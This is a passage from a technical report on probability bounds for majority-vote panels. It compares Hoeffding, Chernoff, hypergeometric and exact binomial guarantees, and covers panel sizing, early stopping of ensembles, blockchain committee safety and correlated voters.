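Dudley (2007), in *An exposition of the Uhlmann (1966) inequality*, presents Werner Uhlmann's direct proof of this comparison for thresholds at least one vote away from the mean. The proof also shows that the tail rises steadily towards the binomial value as the pool grows with its proportions fixed. Dudley's exposition shows that the majority vote of an odd panel does not need the one-vote margin, so whenever more than half of the pool is right, the panel errs no more often than independent voters with the same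 accuracy. For example, if six voters in a pool of 11 are right, a panel of three errs 42.4% of the time, compared with 43.2% for independent voters. The panel errs when at least two of its voters are wrong, and two is only 0.64 above the mean number of wrong votes.

### Exchanging the panel and the wrong voters

The binomial sum still does not depend on the size of the pool. Mannalath and colleagues recover some of the lost information by exchanging the roles of n and M. The count W is the size of the overlap between the panel and the set of wrong voters, and its distribution is the same whichever of the two sets is chosen at random. W can therefore be treated as the number of the M wrong voters who get onto the panel. Each gets on with probability n/N, the sampling fraction, so W also obeys the binomial bound for M trials with that probability.

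In a pool of 50 with 15 wrong voters, the exchange replaces 21 trials at 0.3 with 15 trials at 0.42. The binomial bound on the panel's error falls from 0.026 to 0.014, and the Chernoff bound falls from 0.102 to 0.049. The exact error is 0.0042. In simulations, Mannalath and colleagues found that the binomial with fewer trials always gave the better bound. For the pool of 100, the exchange would raise the binomial bound from 0.026 to 0.036, because the panel of 21 is smaller than the group of 30 wrong voters.

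They also derive a factorial moment bound, which counts all-wrong groups as Chvátal's proof does, but only groups of one size. A panel with at least 11 wrong votes contains at least C(11, 8) = 165 all-wrong groups of eight. A panel of 21 from the pool of 100 contains 6.40 such groups on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least 11 wrong votes is at most 6.40/165, or 0.039. A group size of eight gives the smallest bound here, and the paper includes a formula for the best size.

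The best single group size always gives a bound at least as good as Chvátal's method. The quantity τ^k is the sum of C(k, j)(τ − 1)^j over all group sizes j up to k, and the mean of τ^W is at least the same sum with C(k, j) replaced by the mean of C(W, j). The ratio of the mean of τ^W to τ^k is therefore at least a weighted average of the bounds for the separate group sizes, which cannot be smaller than the smallest of those bounds.

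Greene and Wellner extend sharp binomial estimates to the hypergeometric distribution. Their main bound has the factor 1 − n/N in the exponent, a stronger correction than Serfling's, and a leading factor that shrinks as the deviation grows. It applies when the panel is smaller than the group of wrong voters and that group is at most half of the pool. The table compares the bounds for a panel of 21 drawn from a pool of 100 voters, 30 of whom are wrong.

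| Method | Panel error at most | Accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chvátal | 0.102 | 0.898 |
| Bardenet and Maillard | 0.079 | 0.921 |
| Serfling | 0.072 | 0.928 |
| Factorial moment | 0.039 | 0.961 |
| Binomial sum | 0.026 | 0.974 |
| Greene and Wellner | 0.022 | 0.978 |
| Exact hypergeometric sum | 0.014 | 0.986 |

Greene and Wellner also apply Bennett's inequality to the equivalent independent voters, using the exact variance of 3.52. This gives 0.103 here, no better than Chvátal's bound. They suggest using the Bennett version when the counted kind, here the wrong voters, makes up less than a tenth of the pool, and the main bound otherwise.

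### How many voters to draw

If 70 of 100 voters are right on every question, a larger panel is always at least as good. In practice the number of wrong voters varies from question to question, so the largest panel may not be the best. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) analyses an ensemble that picks a fresh random panel for each question. The overall error rate is the average of the hypergeometric error rates for each number of wrong voters, weighted by how often that number occurs.

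Bax calculates the effect of adding two voters to the panel, much as in the proof of Condorcet's theorem. If M of the N voters in the pool are wrong on a question, the change in error has the sign of 2M − N. Adding two voters therefore lowers the error on questions where most of the pool is right and raises it where most of the pool is wrong. It has no effect once the pool's minority is too small to form a majority of the panel.

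These opposing effects can make any odd panel size the best. For example, a pool of 11 voters might have two wrong voters on 90% of the questions and eight on the other 10%. The table shows the error rate for each panel size.

| Panel size | Two voters wrong | Eight voters wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 72.7% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 84.8% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 93.9% | 9.4% |
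| 7 or more | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Five voters always outvote the two wrong ones on the common questions, and they have a small chance of winning a hard question by including all three right voters. Seven or more voters always lose the hard questions, because a majority would need at least four right votes. Bax's proof uses the same construction for any pool and any odd target size. For 101 classifiers with an average error rate of 0.3, Bax also found, for each odd size from 1 to 99, a distribution of wrong votes that makes that size the best.

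Picking the panel size therefore requires data. Bax recommends counting how many of the pool's voters are wrong on each labelled test question and then calculating the hypergeometric error for every panel size. These estimates have the same mean as those from running random panels of each size on the test questions and counting their mistakes, but their variance is never larger because the calculation removes the randomness of drawing panels. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the errors of all the estimates at once. With 10,000 test questions and 101 classifiers, all the estimates are within two percentage points of the true error rates with 95% confidence.

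### Stopping a vote early

A panel can also be a stage in a larger vote. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, run the members of an ensemble one at a time in random order and stop when the outcome looks settled. They aim to match the full ensemble's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct, and measure failure by the disagreement rate, the probability that the early answer differs from the full ensemble's. The early answer's error rate is at most the full ensemble's error rate plus the disagreement rate.

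After i of N members have voted, the number of yes votes is hypergeometric. Suppose 19 of the first 20 trees in a forest of 101 vote yes. If only 50 of the 101 would vote yes, making the full vote no, the chance of at least 19 yes votes in the first 20 is about 2.4 in a million. The binomial distribution gives 17 in a million. But a program that checks after every tree has many chances to stop wrongly, so the bound for a single check does not limit how often the early result disagrees with the full vote.

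Kalman and Moscovich handle this by optimising the whole stopping rule, which sets a probability of stopping for every pair (trees run, yes votes so far). They rewrite the problem so that the expected number of trees run and the disagreement rate are both linear in the unknowns, then find the best rule with a linear program. Their most cautious version keeps the disagreement rate below the chosen limit however many trees would vote yes, and assumes only that the trees run in random order. Another version learns from calibration questions how the votes usually split. It runs fewer trees but guarantees the disagreement rate only on average, for questions like those in the calibration set.

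The table shows results for the calibrated version on forests of 101 trees, with a limit of 0.1% on disagreement.

| Task | Trees run | Error, full forest | Error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour from pixels | 1.15% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Forest cover type | 13.02% | 4.05% | 4.07% |
| Diabetes | 16.50% | 14.17% | 14.16% |
| Hospital readmission | 57.58% | 35.90% | 35.90% |
| Winner of a Dota 2 game | 71.32% | 42.43% | 42.43% |

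The savings are large because the trees usually vote almost unanimously, so a few of them are enough to predict the outcome. On the last two tasks the votes cluster near an even split, and the program has to run most of the forest to determine which side is ahead. On the skin task the program runs little more than one tree per question on average, and the error triples but stays within the 0.1-point limit. An earlier method by Schwing and colleagues sets its stopping thresholds as if the trees voted independently, which they don't in a random forest.

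The method does not directly handle weighted votes, more than two answers, or ensembles that must run in a fixed order. It also does not apply to forests that average the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes, as scikit-learn does by default.

### Committees with an honest majority

Designers of distributed systems use hypergeometric bounds to decide how large a random committee must be. A sharded blockchain divides its computers, called nodes, into committees that each process a share of the transactions. Some nodes may be malicious. These correspond to wrong voters, and a committee is safe if more than half of its members are honest.

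Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain*, consider a network of 4,000 nodes, of which 1,333 are malicious, and a committee of c = 240. The committee has 80 malicious members on average and fails if it has at least 120. They simplify Chvátal's bound, exp(−c D(1/2||f)), where f is the malicious share, to e^(−c/12).

The simplification is wrong if the logarithms are natural, as the e in the formula requires. For f = 1/3,

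D(1/2||1/3) = ½ ln(9/8) = 0.0589,

which is less than 1/12 = 0.0833. Replacing the exponent with a larger one makes the formula smaller than Chvátal's bound, so it no longer has to exceed the true probability. At c = 240 it does not. The printed formula gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, while the exact hypergeometric sum is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, about 13 times as large. The paper itself states a figure of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ from the hypergeometric distribution and plots the exact probabilities as an illustration of the formula. Chvátal's bound, correctly evaluated, is 7.2 × 10⁻⁷.

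The likely cause is a change of logarithm base. In base 2, D(1/2||1/3) is 0.085, just above 1/12, so 2^(−c/12) is a valid bound for f = 1/3, but e^(−c/12) is not.

The error does not affect the paper's numerical claim that 20 committees of 240 all have honest majorities except with probability 6 × 10⁻⁷, because that claim uses the hypergeometric figure. The argument that failure becomes negligible as the network grows also still holds, with an exponent of about c/17 instead of c/12. But an engineer who sized a committee with the printed formula would make it too small. For a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, the formula gives 249 members, but the exact probability for 240 members is too high for nine more to be enough. Chvátal's bound gives 352, which is safe but more than necessary.

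## Why the guarantees fall short of the true accuracy

Suppose 21 voters err independently and each is right with probability 0.7, exactly as the model assumes. Their majority errs with probability 0.0264, while the Hoeffding bound allows an error of up to 0.186, about seven times as much. Since the model's assumptions hold, the whole gap comes from the algebra that turns the binomial sum into a short formula. Three steps in that algebra loosen the bound, and the table shows the effect of undoing them one at a time.

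| Step undone | Bound before | Bound after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring to one half instead of to 11 wrong votes | 0.186 | 0.122 | 1.53 |
| Replacing the relative entropy with a square | 0.122 | 0.102 | 1.19 |
| Dropping a factor of order 1/√n | 0.102 | 0.0264 | 3.88 |

The three factors multiply to 7.06. Undoing the second step before the first would change their factors to 1.16 and 1.56 but leave the third unchanged. As the number of voters n increases, the first factor stays nearly constant, the second grows exponentially and the third grows like the square root of n.

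### Measuring to one half

With 21 voters, a wrong majority needs at least 11 votes, so a bound can use 11/21 as the failing share. Published guarantees often use one half instead because it makes it easier to solve for n, the number of voters. Aksu's vote law uses one half, as does the matching theorem in *Debate or Vote* (2025), a paper on panels of language-model agents.

Write d for p − 1/2. Measured to (n+1)/2 wrong votes, the Hoeffding exponent is

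2(nd + 1/2)²/n = 2nd² + 2d + 1/(2n),

compared with 2nd² when measured to one half. The extra 2d does not grow with n. It shrinks the bound by a factor of about e^(2d), or 1.49 at p = 0.7, and 1/d more voters would have the same effect. Measuring to one half therefore wastes about five voters at p = 0.7 and 20 at p = 0.55.

*Central Binomial Tail Bounds* (Telgarsky, 2009) gives a version of the Chernoff bound that counts whole votes when n is odd. It equals (4pq)^(n/2) multiplied by √(q/p) and by a correction that tends to 1 as n grows. At p = 0.7, counting whole votes therefore divides the bound by about 1.53 in a large panel.

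### The quadratic exponent

The Hoeffding bound replaces the relative entropy D(1/2||p) with the smaller 2(p − 1/2)². The ratio between the two depends only on p, so a larger panel does not reduce it. The last column shows how many times larger the Hoeffding bound is than the Chernoff bound for 21 voters, with both evaluated at a vote share of one half.

| Voter accuracy | Hoeffding exponent | Chernoff exponent | Ratio of exponents | Ratio of bounds, 21 voters |
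|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.0800 | 0.0872 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.3200 | 0.5108 | 1.60 | 55 |

At p = 0.7, the Hoeffding bound on the majority's error is 1.16 times the Chernoff bound for 21 voters and 4.2 times for 201. At p = 0.9, a majority of 21 errs about 1.4 times in a million, while the Chernoff bound allows 22 errors in a million and the Hoeffding bound about 1,200.

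Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each vote counts as a number between 0 and 1. Such a number can have a variance of up to 1/4, but a vote's actual variance is pq, which is 0.21 at p = 0.7 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so the inequality overstates the variance more as the voters get better. Bernstein's inequality does use the variance, but Telgarsky shows that for a majority it gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's only when voters err less than a quarter of the time, and that it never gives a tighter bound than Chernoff's.

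A similar loss occurs in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), which bounds the chance that a wrong answer b gets at least as many votes as the right answer a among N sampled solutions. If a sample gives these answers with probabilities p_a and p_b, the bound is exp(−N(√p_a − √p_b)²). On a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability of the right answer and q = 1 − p, the exponent per vote is 1 − 2√(pq). At p = 0.7 this is 0.0835, between Hoeffding's 0.0800 and Chernoff's 0.0872. The proof reaches the Chernoff exponent, then weakens it in the last step by replacing a logarithm with a simpler expression.

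With more than two possible answers, this bound can be much tighter than Hoeffding's. In the earlier question, 30% of a model's samples are right, 20% give the same wrong answer and the rest are spread over other answers. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the right answer's lead, requires about 920 votes to cut the chance of losing to that wrong answer to 1%. The bound with square roots requires 456, because it accounts for the half of the samples that vote for neither answer and leave the lead unchanged. The normal approximation gives about 270.

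### The missing factor

The largest loss for 21 voters remains even with the right exponent and threshold. Let W be the number of wrong votes, k the number of wrong votes at which the panel fails, and B = exp(−n D(k/n||q)) the Chernoff bound evaluated at k.

Chvátal's argument reweights the panel into a second one, whose voters each err at the rate k/n, so that

Pr(W = k) = B × Pr(the second panel casts exactly k wrong votes).

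When 21 independent voters are each right with probability 0.7, they cast exactly 11 wrong votes with probability 0.0176. This equals the Chernoff bound, 0.102, times 0.172, the probability of exactly 11 wrong votes from a second panel whose voters each err with probability 11/21. The second panel casts 11 wrong votes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so it casts exactly 11 only about 17% of the time.

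The true error accounts for 0.0264 of the 0.102 bound. Another 0.0423 comes from the terms for ten or fewer wrong votes, which Chvátal adds to complete the binomial sum even though the panel is right in those cases. The remaining 0.0338 comes from multiplying the terms for 12 or more wrong votes by powers of τ.

To bound the true error from below, we need a lower bound on the second panel's probability of exactly k wrong votes. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) derives one from the fact that k is that panel's most likely number of wrong votes. Only n + 1 numbers are possible, so k has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1). For 21 voters, the resulting lower bound on the error is 0.0047.

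A sharper argument replaces n + 1 with √(2n). It appears in Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a paper on testing whether changes to a self-improving AI system are real improvements. Write each factorial as j! = A_j × j^(j+1/2) × e^(−j), which defines the numbers A_j. Substituting these into the second panel's binomial probability cancels most of the terms and leaves

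Pr(the second panel casts exactly k wrong votes) = F × √(n/(k(n − k))), where F = A_n/(A_k A_(n−k)).

The ratio A_(j+1)/A_j rises with j, so adding a voter to either the k wrong voters or the n − k right ones never lowers F. F is therefore smallest with one voter in each group, where it equals A_2/A_1² = 1/√8. The product k(n − k) is at most n²/4, so the square root is at least 2/√n. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the probability is at least 2/√(8n) = 1/√(2n). If k = n, the probability is 1.

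The panel fails at least as often as it casts exactly k wrong votes, so its error lies between two multiples of the same exponential:

B/√(2n) ≤ panel error ≤ B.

The Chernoff bound overstates the error of a majority vote by a factor of at most √(2n), which is 6.5 for 21 voters and 20 for 201. For 21 voters who are each correct with probability 0.7, the error must therefore lie between 0.0158 and 0.102.

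The lower bound requires the threshold to be a whole number of votes. If the simpler (4pq)^(n/2) replaces B, the lower bound can exceed the true error. For 21 voters at p = 0.99, it is nine times the true error.

Zhu, Li and Hayashi (2022), in *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities*, give the limit of the missing factor. For a majority vote, the true error divided by B approaches

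(p/(2p − 1)) × √(2/(πn)),

which is 1.40/√n at p = 0.7. The Chernoff bound is thus about ten times too high for 201 voters. Zhu and colleagues point out that no constant limits the ratio of the Chernoff bound to the true tail.

### A better elementary bound

A geometric series recovers most of the missing factor. Let n = 2m + 1, so that the panel fails at m + 1 wrong votes. Dividing one binomial probability by the one before it gives

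Pr(W = i + 1)/Pr(W = i) = ((n − i)/(i + 1)) × (q/p).

When i is m + 1 or more, the first fraction is below 1, so each term is less than q/p times the one before it. The first term is C(2m+1, m) p^m q^(m+1). If p > 1/2, the series sums to at most the first term divided by 1 − q/p, and therefore

panel error ≤ C(2m+1, m) (pq)^(m+1)/(2p − 1).

For 21 voters who are each right with probability 0.7, this bound on the majority's error is 352,716 × 0.21^11/0.4 = 0.0309, which guarantees an accuracy of 0.969. The Chernoff bound measured to 11 wrong votes guarantees 0.898, and the true accuracy is 0.974. Replacing q/p with the exact ratio of the first two terms, (10/12) × (3/7), lowers the error bound to 0.0275, the value found at the start of the report.

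The binomial coefficient makes this formula harder to solve for n. Telgarsky has a version without it:

panel error ≤ (4pq)^((n+1)/2)/((2p − 1)√(2π(n + 1))).

For the 21 voters this is 0.0312. Telgarsky's proof starts from the identity behind Condorcet's theorem: a panel's error equals the total gain from all the pairs of voters that could still join. It then bounds each gain with Stirling's formula for factorials. The bound is useless when p is close to 1/2, because it divides by 2p − 1, which is then close to zero. His other simple bound, (4pq)^((n+1)/2)/2, covers that case and is exact at p = 1/2. For 21 voters, it is the smaller of the two when p is below about 0.585, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.0735.

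More elaborate formulas bracket the true error closely. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the error of 21 voters at 0.7.

| Method | Error at least | Error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound and its lower counterpart | 0.0158 | 0.102 |
| Telgarsky, elementary formulas | 0.0252 | 0.0312 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.0262 | 0.0275 |
| Telgarsky, using the normal distribution | 0.0262 | 0.0267 |
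| Exact sum | 0.0264 | 0.0264 |

The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues is at most 89/44 (about 2.02) times their lower bound, whatever the panel size, threshold or accuracy. Their numerical evidence suggests that the lower bound is within a factor of about 1.26 of the true value. Either bound can be computed in a fixed number of arithmetic operations, however many voters there are.

Greene and Wellner quote a bound by León and Perron that also restores the missing factor, without changing Hoeffding's exponent. It multiplies the whole-vote Hoeffding bound by a factor of order 1/√n, which gives 0.0384 for the 21 voters, compared with 0.122 without the factor. But the exponent is still too small, so the ordinary Chernoff bound in whole votes is better for panels of more than about 350 voters at p = 0.7.

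### When a guarantee is useless

A single voter is right with probability p, so a guarantee below p gives no reason to use a panel. The Hoeffding guarantee reaches p only when exp(−2n(p − 1/2)²) is at most q, which means

n ≥ ln(1/q)/(2(p − 1/2)²).

The table shows the smallest odd panel whose guaranteed accuracy is at least that of a single voter. The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds used here limit the probability that at most half the votes are correct.

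| Voter accuracy | Hoeffding | Chernoff | Geometric series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 47 | 45 | 13 |
| 0.55 | 161 | 159 | 49 |

Three voters do better than one at all these accuracies. A panel of 15 voters at p = 0.7 is right 95% of the time, but the Hoeffding bound guarantees less than 70%.

The gap remains even when the voters are very accurate. Three independent voters who are each right 95% of the time have a majority accuracy of 99.3%, but the theorem in *Debate or Vote* guarantees only 70.3%. The guarantee does not reach 95% until the panel has nine voters.

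For 21 voters at p = 0.6, the true majority accuracy is 0.826. The Hoeffding bound guarantees 0.343, which is below the 0.5 of a coin toss, and the Chernoff bound evaluated at a threshold of one half guarantees 0.349. Cantelli's inequality guarantees 0.467, although it uses only the variance, and the geometric series bound guarantees 0.732.

Exponential bounds are weak here because the threshold is so near the mean. The panel casts 8.4 wrong votes on average, and the majority threshold of 10.5 is less than one standard deviation above that. An error is not rare at this distance, and the exponential has barely begun to fall. At p = 0.6, Cantelli's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's for every panel with an odd number of voters up to 65.

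A loose guarantee has a practical cost when a system uses it to decide whether to answer. *BARS* (2026) describes a sampling method that tries to identify the most common of several categories within a limited budget, and refuses to answer when it cannot promise an error of at most p*. In one branch it answers only if

(K̄ − 1) exp(−N d²/2) ≤ p*,

where N is the number of samples, K̄ is an upper limit on the number of categories and d is a cautious estimate of the leader's margin as a share of the votes.

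Suppose there are two categories with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and p* is 5%. Even with the exact margin, this rule refuses to answer with 17 samples, although their majority would be right 96% of the time, and it needs 38 samples to answer. If all that is known is that there are at most ten categories, it needs 65. The paper shows that the error in identifying the leader stays below the limit when the method answers. It reports the refusals caused by overstating the number of categories but does not remove them, because no argument that covers every distribution can.

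### Slack measured in voters

The slack can also be measured in extra voters. To guarantee 95% accuracy at p = 0.7, the Hoeffding rule requires 39 voters, but 17 are enough. Fifteen miss the target by about a thousandth of a percentage point. For an error of one in a million, the rule requires 173 voters, but 131 are enough. The table divides the extra voters among the three losses by undoing the losses in the same order as before.

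| Target error | Hoeffding panel | Excess from one half | Excess from the square | Excess from the missing factor | Exact panel | Hoeffding ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 17 | 2.29 |
| 1% | 59 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 31 | 1.90 |
| One in a million | 173 | 4 | 14 | 24 | 131 | 1.32 |
| One in a trillion | 347 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 285 | 1.22 |

The ratio in the last column falls towards 1.09, the ratio of the two exponents at p = 0.7. For a large panel, the true error is close to a constant times e^(−0.0872n)/√n. Setting this equal to a target error δ and taking logarithms gives

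0.0872n + ½ ln n ≈ ln(1/δ) + a constant.

The Hoeffding rule is 0.08n = ln(1/δ), so it requires ln(1/δ)/0.08 voters. As δ shrinks, the ½ ln n term and the constant become small beside ln(1/δ), and the number of voters actually needed is close to ln(1/δ)/0.0872. The ratio of the two numbers therefore approaches 0.0872/0.08 = 1.09, but slowly. For an error of 10^(−100), the Hoeffding rule requires 2,879 voters and the true number is about 2,600, a ratio of 1.11.

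At p = 0.9 the ratio tends to 1.60 instead, so the Hoeffding rule requires about 60% too many voters even when the target is very strict.

The geometric-series bound requires 17, 33, 131 and 285 voters for the four targets, which matches the exact panel size in all but one case. The two-sided bound on the error also gives lower and upper limits on the panel size. For one error in a million, the lower bound shows that 121 voters are too few, and the Chernoff bound in whole votes shows that 155 are enough.

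### The case for loose bounds

The Hoeffding rule takes one line and shows how the panel size depends on the margin more clearly than any table of binomial sums. This simplicity helps when the panel is one part of a larger argument. *Quantum Algorithm for Lexicographically Minimal String Rotation* (2020) repeats a yes-or-no query that is right at least two thirds of the time and takes the majority answer. With 36 ln m queries, rounded up, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by 1/m² for every m. For m = 1,000 that means 249 queries, although 193 would be enough. The excess is a constant factor, so it does not change how the algorithm's running time grows.

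Loose constants are also harmless in a proof about a limit. For 10,000 voters with an average accuracy of 0.6, the version of the inequality that Arrhenius and Markström use bounds the error by 2e^(−100) instead of e^(−200), but both bounds tend to zero as the number of voters grows, which is all their proof requires.

A bound can hold for every n without being as loose as Hoeffding's. The geometric-series bound does, and it gives the same limits when p is fixed. Anyone who needs the accuracy of a particular panel can compute the binomial sum instead.

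Sun and colleagues use an exact sum in this way to compare a modified AI system with the current one on the M tasks where the two get different results. They compute the exact probability that a fair coin would give the modified system at least as many wins as it got. If M is 100 and the chance of a false alarm must be at most 0.1%, the exact test requires 66 wins. The Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds both require 69, so a modified system that wins 66, 67 or 68 of the tasks would fail only because the bounds are loose.

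The normal approximation is as simple as the Hoeffding bound and much closer to the true error, but it does not give a guarantee. With the usual half-vote correction, it puts the error of the 21 voters at 0.0228, below the true 0.0264. Without the correction it gives 0.0126, and by a theorem of Slud that Telgarsky discusses, this version never exceeds the true error of a majority like this one. Adding a margin for the approximation's error gives a valid bound, but one too loose to be useful for small panels. *The Poisson binomial distribution* quotes a margin of 0.7915 divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.38 for 21 voters with accuracy 0.7.

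### Unequal voters

Hoeffding's bound needs only the voters' average accuracy, which seems to be the strongest reason to prefer it. Hoeffding's 1956 theorem removes most of this advantage, because it shows that the binomial sum, and so the geometric-series bound, is also a valid guarantee for voters of unequal accuracy when their average is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n). For a panel of 21 voters with an average accuracy of 0.7, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 0.974, while Hoeffding's bound guarantees 0.814.

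The binomial sum also gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality when only a limit on each voter's error is known. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses language models to emulate human voters, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the majority of repeated runs that err independently with probability at most δ < 1/2. The binomial sum with error rate δ is a valid bound for any margin, because lowering one voter's error rate can never make the majority worse. If no run errs more than 30% of the time, the binomial sum limits the majority error of 21 runs to 0.0264, while Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 0.186.

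When the average accuracy is too close to 1/2 for the 1956 theorem, the binomial sum still gives a guarantee if it uses the geometric mean of the voters' accuracies, which is the n-th root of their product. A result in *The Poisson binomial distribution* implies that a panel is at least as accurate as a panel of the same size whose voters all have that accuracy. For example, 11 voters at 0.55 and ten at 0.48 have an average of 0.517, below the 0.524 required for 21 voters. Their geometric mean is 0.515, and the binomial sum at that value guarantees an accuracy of about 0.557, compared with about 0.012 from the Hoeffding bound.

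A short proof is also easier to check by computer, but a majority bound can be checked this way without Hoeffding's inequality. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves such a bound for independent workers who may differ in reliability, each with an error rate of at most 1/2 − γ for some γ > 0. The proof counts patterns of failures, and the paper formalises it in the proof checker Lean using the mathematics library Mathlib. Because the number of patterns is finite, the proof avoids the technical conditions that a general theorem about random quantities would need.

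Hoeffding's inequality is still needed when voters report degrees of confidence and the panel follows the average, because the binomial sum can underestimate the panel's error probability. Suppose each of three independent voters reports a confidence of 1 in the right answer with probability 0.6 and a confidence of 0.25 with probability 0.4. The mean report is 0.7. The panel's average is at or below one half whenever at least two reports are 0.25, which happens with probability 0.352. The binomial sum for three yes-or-no voters at 0.7 is 0.216, so it would overstate the panel's accuracy. The Hoeffding bound on the error probability is 0.787, which is loose but valid.

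## When votes are dependent or their accuracy is uncertain

When the voters fit the model, the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy. If votes depend on one another, or if the value used for p is too high, the guaranteed accuracy can be higher than the panel's true accuracy.

### Questions of unequal difficulty

Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the other half, an average of 0.7. A majority of 21 voters is almost never wrong on an easy question, but it is right only 32.1% of the time on a hard one. Over all questions the panel is right 66.0% of the time, less often than a single voter. With p = 0.7, the Hoeffding bound gives at least 81.4%, and the binomial sum gives 97.4%.

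These votes are independent on any one question but dependent across questions, because a right vote is evidence that the question is easy. Two voters are both right with probability (0.95² + 0.45²)/2 = 0.5525, compared with 0.49 for independent voters. If one voter is right, the chance that another is right rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The covariance of the two votes, 0.5525 − 0.49 = 0.0625, equals the variance of voter accuracy across questions. Dividing it by pq = 0.21 gives a correlation of 0.30.

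Accuracy is highest among odd panels with three voters, at 70.9%. Panels of seven or more do worse than one voter, and very large panels approach 50%. More generally, suppose the votes are independent given some shared circumstance S, such as the question, and each is right with probability p(S). Aksu proves that the panel's error tends to the probability that p(S) is below 1/2 as the panel grows, provided p(S) is never exactly 1/2. This follows from applying the weak law of large numbers to each circumstance separately.

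If p(S) is always above 1/2, the error still tends to zero, but more slowly than it would for independent votes with the same average accuracy. With accuracies of 0.85 and 0.55 on the two halves, the average is again 0.7, and the majority of 201 voters errs about 4% of the time. The Hoeffding bound at 0.7 is one in ten million.

Votes on a single question are plausibly independent, but p may be below 1/2. When we average over questions, p is plausibly above 1/2, but the votes are dependent. In the working paper *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) describe a fundamental tension between the independence and the competence of voters. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace the classical premises with weaker ones and prove that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. Their premises must exclude the example above, where large groups do worse than small ones.

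### The largest error that dependence can cause

Bax gives the largest possible majority error when only the voters' average error rate q is known, with q below 1/2 and n odd:

2q(1 − 1/(n+1)).

For 21 voters who each err with probability q = 0.3, the majority errs with probability at most 0.573. The panel casts 21 × 0.3 = 6.3 wrong votes on average, and a wrong majority requires at least 11 wrong votes. If the majority errs with probability e, the average number of wrong votes is at least 11e, so e is at most 6.3/11 ≈ 0.573.

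The panel's error rate reaches this maximum when errors occur only in the narrowest possible wrong majorities. With probability 0.573, exactly 11 of the 21 voters, chosen at random, are wrong, and otherwise none are. Each voter then errs with probability 0.573 × 11/21 = 0.3. Bax's example has three classifiers that each err on 10% of the questions. If each of the three pairs errs together on a different 5% of the questions, the majority errs on 15%.

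Without independence, the guaranteed accuracy of the vote is therefore 0.427 for the 21 voters, worse than a coin toss. The maximum error of the vote is never smaller than q, so average accuracy alone is not enough to prove that voting helps. To guarantee 95% accuracy this way, the 21 voters would have to be right at least 97.4% of the time on average.

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, call such contrived panels pathological and define a condition, competence, that excludes them. Let W be the share of voters who are wrong on a randomly chosen question. An ensemble is competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2, W falls between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. In other words, correct majorities within any given margin must be at least as common as wrong majorities within the same margin. The majority vote of a competent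 ensemble has an error rate no higher than the average error rate of its members.

Theisen and colleagues found that neural networks and decision trees satisfied competence on held-out data across a range of tasks. Competence fails for the voters whose accuracy is 0.95 on easy questions and 0.45 on hard ones. In a large panel of them, W is close to either 0.05 or 0.55, so the majority vote has many narrow defeats and no narrow wins.

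### An error floor from a shared factor

Real panels usually lie between independence and the worst case. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model with one shared factor. Voter j has a hidden score

Z_j = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ_j,

where U is common to all voters, ξ_j belongs to voter j alone, and all of them are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The factor U can stand for how easy the question is. A voter errs when the score is below τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ is the normal distribution function, so each voter errs with probability 1 − p. The hidden scores of any two voters have correlation ρ.

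Once U is fixed at a value u, the votes are independent, and each voter errs with probability Φ((τ − √ρ u)/√(1 − ρ)). This is more than one half exactly when u is below τ/√ρ. By Aksu's rule, the error of a very large panel is the probability that U is that low:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√ρ).

With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the error floor is Φ(−0.524/0.447) = Φ(−1.17), or about 12%. The floor is 4.9% at ρ = 0.1 and 22.9% at ρ = 0.5.

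Turkmen and colleagues prove that this is the limit even for the best way of combining the votes. The limit also applies to small panels, because a rule for a larger panel can ignore the extra voters. With ρ = 0.2, 21 voters err about 15% of the time, compared with 2.6% if they were independent. The Hoeffding bound is 18.6%, which happens to be loose enough to hold despite the dependence. With 27 or more voters, the bound is below the limit and no longer holds.

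The ρ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, which is larger than the correlation r between errors. At p = 0.7, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.12, so using a measured error correlation as ρ gives a floor that is too low.

Even the correct error correlation does not determine the floor. The table compares four kinds of variation between questions, all with an average accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.2.

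| How accuracy varies between questions | Error of a very large panel |
|---|---|
| 0.55 on 65% of questions, 0.98 on the rest | 0% |
| One shared normal factor (ρ = 0.33) | 18% |
| Beta distribution | 18% |
| 0.49 on 49% of questions, 0.90 on the rest | 49% |

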